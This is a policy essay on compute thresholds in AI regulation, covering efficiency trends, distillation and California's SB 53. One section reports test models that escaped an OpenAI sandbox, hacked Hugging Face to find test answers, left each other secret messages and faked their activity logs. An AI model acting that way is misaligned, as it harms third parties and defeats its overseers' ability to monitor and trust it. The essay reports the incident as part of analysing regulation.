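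Very large differences in compute are also still informative. In the 2023 data, every model trained with less than 10^24 operations scored below GPT-4 and Claude 2. In 2025, the two highest-scoring models with known compute, GPT-5 and Grok 4, were both above the EU's 10^25 threshold, but Qwen3-235B Thinking was below it and scored close to them. Hooker's evidence is therefore strong against using compute to rank models or decide what safety measures each one needs, but weaker against using it to choose models for testing, provided the threshold is well below the frontier and regulators have another way to include models the threshold misses.

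*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) takes a similar middle position. It calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advises governments to be ready to change both the metric and the threshold value. *Beyond Training* (2026) also keeps compute, but only as a first screen.

### Biological models

All of this evidence concerns general-purpose language models. Scientists also train specialised models on DNA or protein sequences, and these can be useful for designing organisms even if they cannot answer questions about law, history or programming. Heim and Koessler limit their argument to general-purpose models. They accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks, and that other rules would have to address those risks.

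Executive Order 14110, which is no longer in force, dealt with this by setting a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold. The California and EU thresholds apply only to general-purpose models.

Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, which by the 6ND formula took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a quarter of the EU's main threshold and about a forty-fifth of California's. Later that year, researchers used models from the Evo family to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of roughly 300 designs produced working viruses. This shows that designing a working virus does not require a training run anywhere near 10^26 operations. It did not demonstrate a weapon,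 because these viruses do not infect people, and making them took a laboratory and expert staff.

A lower compute threshold for biological models would catch more of them, but it would still not account for training data, which can affect how dangerous a model is. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants, and the model performs poorly on those viruses as a result. Training on those genomes in place of an equal amount of other DNA would have taken the same number of operations.

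## Why a given capability needs less training compute over time

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, and its much smaller gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about the same number of operations to train, but the newer model scores far higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Anson Ho uses the pair in his February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, to illustrate how much more capability developers now get from each operation. Researchers call this improvement algorithmic efficiency, although part of it comes from better data rather than better algorithms. As efficiency rises, the models just below a threshold fixed in operations become more capable every year.

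### Effective compute and the halving time

The halving time is the number of months in which the compute needed for a fixed result falls by half. If it is h months, a result that once took C operations will, after t months, take:

C × 2^(−t/h)

Effective compute describes the same change for a developer whose budget stays the same. It is the actual number of operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference date:

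effective compute = C × 2^(t/h)

If the training compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a run of 10^25 operations today is equivalent to a run of 8 × 10^25 operations two years ago, and the larger figure is called its effective compute. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, while a tenfold yearly reduction means halving every 3.6 months.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that compute for leading training runs has also grown, about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and that pretraining efficiency improves about threefold a year. Multiplied together, these rates imply that effective compute grows more than tenfold a year.

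### The eight-month estimate

Much of the later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, each tested on how well it predicted standard collections of text, and could use about 230 of them. They then took DeepMind's formula for prediction error and let a model's size N and training data D count for more the later the model appeared:

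L = A/(N × 2^(t/T_N))^a + B/(D × 2^(t/T_D))^b

T_N and T_D are the doubling times of effective size and effective data. (The formula has no E, the error that no model could avoid, because the data were too poor to estimate it.) Compute is about 6ND, so the two rates of improvement add up:

1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D

If effective size and effective data each doubled every 16 months, for example, effective compute would double every eight.

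Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and compared how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Together, the ten best versions gave 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

This historical result covers text prediction and leaves out post-training. Efficiency and budgets rose over the same years, which makes their effects hard to separate. Compounded from 2014 to 2023, the estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues observed no gain of that size between any two models in their data. They warn that their work is not good evidence that a very small model could match a very large one. They also found that 60–95% of the improvement came from growing compute rather than efficiency.

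### What 10^26 operations in 2023 would take now

President Biden's order fixed its threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023. December 2026 is 38 months later, so with a halving time of eight months, the capability that 10^26 operations could have bought then now takes:

10^26 × 2^(−38/8) ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

The answer varies greatly across the confidence interval for the halving time. The table repeats the calculation with halving times of 5 and 14 months, which are close to the ends of that interval.

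| Halving time | Operations needed in December 2026 | Falls to 10^25 | Falls to 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.2 × 10^23 | Early 2025 | Mid-2026 |
| 8 months | 3.7 × 10^24 | Around the end of 2025 | Early 2028 |
| 14 months | 1.5 × 10^25 | Second half of 2027 | Mid-2031 |

The fast and slow estimates differ by a factor of 30. On the slow estimate, the capability would still take more operations than the EU's main threshold. On the middle one, it would take well under half that threshold, and on the fast one, it would be well below the MIRI cap. GPT-4, the leading model in October 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so all three estimates are for a model that nobody had yet built.

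A tonne of ship fuel with 0.5% sulfur will produce as much sulfur dioxide in 2031 as it did in 2020, so regulators of ship fuel don't need such a table.

Rising efficiency helps both large and small developers. Pilz, Heim and Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect, in which more people can afford to train a model of a given capability, from a performance effect, in which everyone gets a better model for the same compute. Because of the performance effect, the developers with the most compute still tend to reach new capabilities first. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a laboratory that uses 3.7 × 10^24 operations in December 2026 can match a model trained with 10^26 in October 2023. A company that uses 10^26 operations in December 2026 has an effective compute of 2.7 × 10^27 in October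 2023 terms, so its proportional lead over the laboratory is unchanged by the efficiency gains.

A high threshold can therefore still identify the developers likely to reach a dangerous capability first, but not the possibly much larger number who reach it a few years later. Those later developers also benefit from cheaper hardware, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists as the other reason training to a given level keeps getting easier. If hardware prices halve every 2.1 years, as in the estimate Heim and Koessler cite, the two trends together cut the cost of a given capability about 76-fold in 38 months, which would bring a $70 million run below $1 million.

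*The Closing Window* (2026) extrapolates the trend. Governments that want to stop dangerous models would have to lower the threshold and then monitor smaller and smaller clusters. If one consumer graphics card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, compute limits would probably stop working altogether.

### Newer estimates

By early 2026, estimates from three different kinds of evidence seemed to agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the eight-month halving time with a guess of about fourfold a year (a six-month halving time) by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about threefold a year (seven and a half months) from the falling price of using open models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, though other estimates are much higher.

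| Source | Basis | Reduction per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 8.4 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues (2025) | Experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× | 11 months |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmark scores | 10× (2× to 400×) | 3.6 months |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* (2025) | Benchmark scores | 16× or 60× | 3 or 2 months |
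| Epoch AI (2026) | Ho's best guess for all training | 10× (2× to 50×) | 3.6 months |

The high figures come from picking a level of capability, finding the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and measuring how fast the requirement fell. In the 2025 paper that sets out the Epoch Capabilities Index, Ho and colleagues used this method to check their other results, but they had few models at each level and called the method quite unreliable. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI's governance researchers, applies it to a different index. The median across capability levels was a 16-fold reduction in compute a year, and the 60-fold figure is an average whose weights the analyst chose by judgment.

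Drawing a line between two models can overstate the rate of progress. In early 2025, Qwen3-235B appeared soon after GPT-4.5, scored two points higher on the ECI and took far less compute to train. A line between them would imply a 79-fold efficiency gain in two months, but most of the difference came from how the two companies chose to train their models. Ho reports that lines like this have produced rates as high as 30,000-fold a year.

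The 60-fold rate also gives a strange result over longer periods. Over the 38 months since October 2023, it would reduce 10^26 operations to about 2 × 10^20, which one H100 could perform in a week. One commenter on the post thought 60-fold was an overestimate but threefold was too low for developers who are catching up, because studies of pretraining leave out the gains from post-training and distillation.

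Statistical formulas like the 2024 study's use more of the data but depend on assumptions. Ho, who co-wrote the study, now says it wrongly assumed that all developers' methods were equally good at any given time. He cites Parker Whitfill's critique that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one. Across all the studies Ho collected, the error bars range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

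Ho guesses that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, counting post-training, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and 50-fold. He calls the evidence shoddy and says his guess might change from day to day. The case for a rate of at least several-fold is stronger than the case for any particular number, because several methods with different weaknesses support it. (The comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b gives two- to fivefold.) These studies give a regulator little basis for writing a single halving time into a statute.

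Ho also doubts that new algorithms explain most of the gain. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, and if efficiency grew tenfold a year it would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. He thinks better data explain much of the difference. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on it. If he is right, inspectors who compared only the designs of two models would miss an important reason why one is more capable.

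### Gains that depend on the size of the run

A second explanation has more direct consequences for thresholds. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main inventions of the past decade one at a time. They trained a small modern model, replaced one component with its older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Most changes saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual savings gives a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but the full set of changes gave a 7.9-fold reduction.

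They then compared two designs at several sizes. The LSTM, the standard design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. The transformer, which replaced it, relies on attention instead. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. The reason is visible in the scaling formula. Suppose the avoidable error falls as C^−a for the old design and as C^−b for the new one, with b larger than a. The factor by which the new design reduces the compute needed then grows in proportion to:

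C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b were equal, the saving would be the same at every scale.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of about 20-fold at 10^16 training operations, less than the improvement in hardware over a decade. At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimate a gain of 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year since 2012. The move from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

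The large-scale figures are extrapolations. Ho points out that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, so the conclusion depends on extending a trend by about five orders of magnitude. The study also had to take its figures for mixture-of-experts designs from other papers, ran no experiments on data, and stopped at 2023.

Even so, it weakens the drift calculation above in a way that the confidence interval does not reflect. Leading developers had already adopted both big changes by October 2023, so neither can happen again. The measured rate of progress also depends on the starting point. In the study's example, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to gain 63% in efficiency each year when measured against LSTMs, but only a constant twofold gain, which does not grow over time, when measured against ordinary transformers. The eight-month figure describes a period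 that included the switch to transformers, so any claim about the years since 2023 needs evidence from those years.

If the gains from new methods depend on scale, a cap on training compute would also stay effective for longer. Developers below the cap would benefit less from new methods than the leading companies do now, and they would have trouble recognising a method whose advantage appears only in large runs. For these reasons, Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute might substantially slow algorithmic progress. Evidence from 2025 is a reason not to rely on this slowdown. Ho notes that capabilities rose that year without much growth in training compute, a rise that better data explain more easily than scale does.

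### Reinforcement learning

Much of the gain since 2024 has come from improvements made after pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Arden Berg that the switch to reasoning models was about equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Epoch AI summarises the same work as showing that reasoning was as large an advance as the transformer on some benchmarks. Epoch AI also found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B gained six points between its April and July 2025 versions, with no change in Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute.

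It is hard to credit reinforcement learning with all of this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that developers expanded it during the same few months that they let models write out long chains of reasoning and spend more compute on each answer. Progress sped up on three of the four measures in that analysis. It did not speed up on the fourth, which is based on a set of unusual programming tasks called WeirdML. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

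The EU and California both count the compute used for reinforcement learning towards a model's training total, but this does little to restore the link between compute and capability, because one operation of reinforcement learning can improve a model as much as many operations of pretraining.

### Distillation

Training on a stronger model's outputs can save even more. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early, small language model that kept 97% of the capability of the model it learned from and took about 3% of the compute. If that ratio held for a model trained with 10^26 operations, its distilled version would take 3 × 10^24, plus the compute used to generate the outputs. There is no good reason to expect the same ratio for a large modern model, and a 3% loss on DistilBERT's tests is weak evidence of how much hacking or biological skill a distilled model would retain.

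Distillation reduces the compute needed to copy an existing capability but not to reach a new one, because someone must first train the stronger model. Under the EU's rules, the compute used to train the stronger model doesn't count toward the distilled model's total.

### Tools and software around the model

Developers also improve finished models by giving them web browsers, code interpreters and memory, or by writing programs that divide a task into steps and call the model for each one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues surveyed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). They estimated that matching the benchmark gains from most of the techniques would take more than five times as much training compute, and for some more than 20 times as much. The techniques helped on different tasks, so their gains cannot simply be multiplied.

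Measures of training compute don't include the software built around a model. Fine-tuning a model to use a tool does count, but it usually takes very little compute. People other than the developer can also write this software months after the model comes out, so an estimate of its abilities that was accurate at release can be too low a year later.

### Inference compute

A model can use more compute when it answers, by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and choosing the best. This compute isn't included in the training total unless the developer trains on the results. *Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass but only 10^24 when it makes repeated attempts. The amount of training compute that can be replaced this way certainly varies between tasks. It should be largest where a program can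 check the answers, as in finding software vulnerabilities, and smallest where nobody can tell a good attempt from a bad one.

Reasoning training can raise a model's score by improving each step of its thinking or by teaching it to use more steps. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in 2025 that more inference compute was the main driver of recent progress. *METR Time Horizons* observes that, if so, progress should soon slow to its pace before 2024, because companies cannot keep lengthening answers so quickly. Progress at one leading company appears to have sped up since October 2025, which counts against the predicted slowdown but does not refute Ord's account of the earlier gains. The same post mentions a reply to Ord by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

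If Ord is right about those gains, they require extra compute every time the model is used, which limits mass use more than rare, serious misuse. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so a request that takes a hundred attempts of 100,000 tokens each needs 2 × 10^18 operations. One H100 could do this in a few hours, and it is one five-millionth of the compute in a training run of 10^25 operations. A company serving a million such requests a day would use as much compute as the training run in five days, but a criminal who needed only one good answer could easily afford the H100 time.

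### A rate that may itself be changing

Evidence from November 2026 suggests that the pace of AI progress is not steady. If the training compute needed for a given capability halved at regular intervals, the problem would be manageable, because a government could write the formula into law and lower the threshold on schedule. The ratio of compute to capability would still change, unlike the fixed ratio behind the sulfur rules, but it would change predictably.

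METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other analyses of the benchmarks gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration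 to help from AI.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that doubling the rate of overall progress requires efficiency to grow more than twice as fast. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Suppose growing compute and growing efficiency each contribute one point of progress a year. To raise the total from two points to four while compute still contributes one, efficiency has to contribute three, or three times as much. If efficiency already supplied two points out of three, it would have to supply five to double the total, or 2.5 times as much. Cotra's figure is about 2.5 to 3 times.

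At that rate, a halving time of eight months would shrink to about three, and a capability that takes 10^26 operations would take 10^25 within nine to eleven months. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 and equal contributions, the halving time would be about four and a half months. These figures are illustrative, because scores on well-specified tasks may overstate progress on messier work, and one company may not be typical. But the possible error is large compared with the time a legislature takes to amend a law.

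Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative so that it would not speed up other developers. A regulator would need much the same information to keep a threshold in line with current methods.

The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster has every reason to give them more chips for experiments. He uses a model in which the pace of progress is proportional to:

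(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Increasing labour tenfold would make progress 3.5 times as fast, and increasing R&D compute tenfold as well would make it ten times as fast. After allowing for the growth in R&D compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, and he concludes that the case for restricting R&D compute is stronger than METR's figure implies. Present thresholds do not restrict R&D compute, so a company can expand the research that reduces the training compute needed for dangerous capabilities without bringing any of its models closer to a threshold.

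## Which models a fixed limit misses and which it covers needlessly

A rule with a compute threshold can miss models below the threshold that it ought to cover, and it can needlessly cover models above the threshold that pose too little risk to justify the effort. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds needless coverage, and raising it does the opposite. In 2026 critics said that California's threshold of 10^26 operations missed dangerous models, while others said that a proposed threshold of 10^25 would burden harmless ones.

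### The hack that California's law left out

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over those days, according to the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing on the incident. OpenAI said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, and a more capable one that it had not. (Bloomberg put the number of models at three.)

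KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how the models escaped during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI traced it to the test.

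OpenAI disclosed all this voluntarily. At the hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. He appears to have meant the law's threshold of harm rather than its compute threshold, because his office added that SB 53 was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) summarises:

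- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage close to $1 billion from the hack, so only deception could have made it reportable, and there is some evidence of that. Mission Local reports that the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research investigated and found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But SB 53 excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and KQED takes this exclusion to cover OpenAI's test. That reading is debatable, since OpenAI designed the test to elicit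 hacking, not the deception of its own staff. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have had to find a materially higher catastrophic risk, and its officials evidently did not.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has instead blamed the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs. He said that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). The threshold is at best half of the explanation, because a developer has to report only if the model is above it and the incident is of a listed kind. By the state's reading, the definition of an incident would have excluded the hack even with a threshold of 10^25 or none at all.

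The compute threshold may also have excluded the hack, depending on how many operations OpenAI used to train the two models. Epoch AI speculatively estimated that GPT-5, an earlier model in the same series, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, so GPT-5.6 Sol could be above or below the threshold.

The law's history also suggests that the compute threshold was not the main problem. Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, objecting that it focused only on the most expensive and largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security". The next year he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack because it gave the state several ways to act. If he is right, the relevant difference between the bills was in their duties and definitions.

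In August OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) reports that the company wants developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another company's security and compromising its confidential information. That would fix the definition of an incident, which left out the July hack. But unless legislators also change the definition of a frontier model, which is based on training compute, the law would still not cover the same hack by a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations.

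California's own review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, followed on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its recommendations. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident, and the state could order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency. Testing during development would cover the stage when the July hack happened. If the standards applied to every AI company, they would no longer miss models that fall below a compute threshold, but they would also apply to firms whose models could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, unless the state adjusted the standards to the risk.

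### Capable models below 10^26

The clearest evidence that California's threshold misses capable models came from McCandlish on 4 December. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some took considerably fewer. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that these totals include post-training, so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving out reinforcement learning.

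McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, and "most" allows for exceptions among the largest. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest models, having used more than 10^26 operations. He thinks the newer Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that several earlier Opus models did not. Before the disclosure, *Over eight months of progress in two* quoted Ryan Greenblatt's speculation that Mythos took about 10^27 operations, which he inferred from Anthropic's total supply of chips. Such inferences deserve less trust now. Nesov had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, which is at least three times too high if they are among those McCandlish meant.

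How serious the gap is depends on these missing totals. If Mythos and Fable are above 10^26, SB 53 covers Anthropic's strongest models but not the next strongest. Anthropic would then have to publish a safety framework as a frontier developer, but it would not have to publish transparency reports or report incidents for models below the limit. If even Mythos and Fable are below 10^26, the law might cover none of the models Anthropic has released. A state official could not tell from public information which is true. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

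The disclosure also worries people who want an international limit on training. backslashN points out that Plan A, one such proposal, would publish new training methods on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models take less than 10^26 operations, smaller and possibly unmonitored clusters could train them. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods developed since have cut the requirement threefold, training an equally capable model would still take 10^26. His starting figure is a guess, though, and further gains in efficiency would soon bring the requirement below 10^26.

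A model can also deserve attention because its safeguards are weak. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed in October that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold, although American government tests had found them far easier to hijack or jailbreak than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. (Hijacking means tricking a model into following an attacker's instructions, and jailbreaking means persuading it to break its safety rules.) Training compute does not indicate this weakness, because a developer can use the same number of operations to train models with strong or weak safeguards. Weak safeguards matter most when a model has a dangerous capability.

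### Models above the line that need little attention

A fixed threshold can also cover a less capable model while missing a more capable one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5's training compute was well above the threshold in California's SB 53 and Qwen3-235B's was far below it, yet GPT-4.5 scored lower. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 before SB 53 took effect, but a developer that trained such a model today would be covered. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* predicts that both errors will grow if the threshold stays where it is, with the law missing efficient new models while still covering older, inefficient ones.

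The number of covered models will also grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Both ranges are 90% confidence intervals. They expected each year to add more models than the last.

Outside counts from 2025 give a starting point for checking these figures. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Reaching the lower figure of 103 by the end of 2028 would take about 20 new models a year, and reaching the higher figure of 306 would take nearly 80. The lower figure seems easy to reach, since a company can release several versions in a year. The Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts counted only a few models above 10^26 FLOP in October 2025, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and expected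 other large developers to exceed that level soon.

McCandlish's statement is a reason to lower the forecast for 10^26. Anthropic is one of the largest developers, and more than a year after the forecast, most of its new models were still below 10^26. Outsiders who overestimated Claude's training compute may have overestimated other companies' models too. The statement affects the forecast for 10^25 much less, because a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations still counts towards it.

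How many models a limit covers needlessly depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to single out the leading developers, it will not need to cover most of the few hundred models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028. If it is meant to find every model with some fixed dangerous capability, more of those models will warrant coverage as training becomes more efficient.

### The proposal for 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 and called its threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers' models.

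On 30 November David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected to the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that this is about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models, so rules meant for the most advanced systems would reach much weaker ones. He also argued that small firms would find compliance costs harder to bear than rich ones, which would help established laboratories against their competitors.

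McCandlish's disclosure four days later weakened the first part of Sacks's argument. A comparison with 10^27 FLOP may be right for the largest models, but some Claude models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold. Sacks was comparing the threshold with the biggest training runs, whereas a regulator cares about what models near the threshold can do.

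His point about cost is stronger, at least for a rule that applies to everyone. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $10 million at the cost per operation that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, and a well-funded start-up can afford that. The smallest developers would probably stay below the proposed threshold. The open project Marin planned a run about a quarter of that size, and the volunteers behind Covenant-72B used far less compute. The rule risks needlessly covering the firms between these projects and the largest companies.

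A test of company size can spare them, and McCandlish's description of the proposal includes one, since it refers to large developers. How much protection this gives depends on where a legislature puts the test. Suppose a start-up with $20 million in revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations:

| Change to a law like SB 53 | What the start-up would owe |
|---|---|
| None, threshold stays at 10^26 | Nothing |
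| 10^25 for every developer | Transparency report and incident reports |
| 10^25 only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Nothing |

If a federal law adopted the version in the last row, Sacks's objection about start-ups would mostly fail. If it instead lowered the threshold that defines a frontier model for all developers and kept the revenue test only for the heavier duties, as SB 53 does now, the objection would still have some force. The revenue cutoff for a "large" developer is also negotiable. While drafting SB 53, legislators raised it from $100 million to $500 million, one of several changes that the California State Assembly says they made to address opponents' concerns.

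A revenue test can also miss very capable models, because a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no product could train one and remain exempt. Some American bills use spending on compute as the test instead, which would cover this laboratory while still exempting most start-ups.

McCandlish also defended the proposal by saying that it might burden Anthropic more than most other developers. Anthropic believes its training is unusually efficient, so it may have more models between 10^25 and 10^26 than its rivals. This makes it less likely that the company chose the number to escape regulation. It does not address Sacks's complaint about competition, because a company with billions in revenue can pay for the extra reports much more easily than a small rival.

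### Could another number have avoided both errors?

A single compute threshold sorts models perfectly only if every model that needs attention took more compute to train than every model that doesn't. If one model that needs attention took less compute than one that doesn't, any threshold will miss the former, cover the latter needlessly, or both.

The eight models from 2025 whose compute and ECI scores appeared earlier include several such pairs. A regulator that wanted to examine every model scoring at least 145 would have examined GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B Thinking. The other five, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.5, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and the first Qwen3-235B, scored below 145.

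| Compute threshold | Models covered | Missed | Covered needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^26 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 10^26 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10^25 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 4.5 × 10^24 | 6 | 0 | 3 |

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered GPT-4.5 needlessly and missed GPT-5, the best model in the group. No threshold avoids both kinds of error. GPT-4.5 took more compute than GPT-5 but scored lower, so any threshold low enough to cover GPT-5 also covers GPT-4.5. The two versions of Qwen3-235B have the same estimated compute, so no threshold can separate them.

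The ECI cut-off of 145 is arbitrary, the index does not measure danger, and eight models are a small sample. The sample also leaves out most of the weaker models trained with between 10^24 and 10^25 operations, so a low threshold would needlessly cover many more models than the table shows. But more data would not remove the pairs in which the model trained with less compute scores higher.

Choosing a threshold therefore means choosing which error to accept. Let M be the harm from missing a model and K the burden of covering one needlessly. In the table, the lowest threshold, 4.5 × 10^24, covers three models needlessly, for a total of 3K. The highest, 4 × 10^26, misses two, for a total of 2M. Of the four thresholds, the lowest has the smallest total if M is more than 1.5 times K, and otherwise the highest does.

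K, the burden of covering a model needlessly, depends on what the law requires for covered models. Under SB 53, a small company has to file a report or two, so a legislature that takes catastrophic risk seriously should accept a good deal of needless coverage to avoid missing one dangerous model. Independent testing at every stage, as California's review recommends, would raise K considerably for a small firm.

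## Changing the compute number as technology changes

Legislators who set a compute threshold must weigh missing dangerous models against covering harmless ones, and they can do this only for current technology. As training becomes more efficient and the largest runs grow, the same threshold soon gives a different balance. A law that keeps compute as its measure can lower the threshold on a schedule, set it as a fraction of the largest known training run, or let an authority revise it.

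*The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the AI company Cohere, recommended "dynamic rather than static thresholds". This recommendation doesn't specify whether the number should rise or fall. A schedule that offsets efficiency gains would lower it, while tying it to the largest training run would raise it as runs grow.

### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

A scheduled threshold falls as fast as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of k each year, a threshold of T operations becomes T/k^t after t years. With k = 3, a threshold of 10^25 operations would fall to 3.3 × 10^24 after one year, 1.1 × 10^24 after two and 3.7 × 10^23 after three.

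This rule suits a government that wants to contain a known danger wherever it appears. Expert help with a biological weapon does not become safer because a leading company has built a stronger model. A schedule also lets developers look up next year's threshold before they plan a training run.

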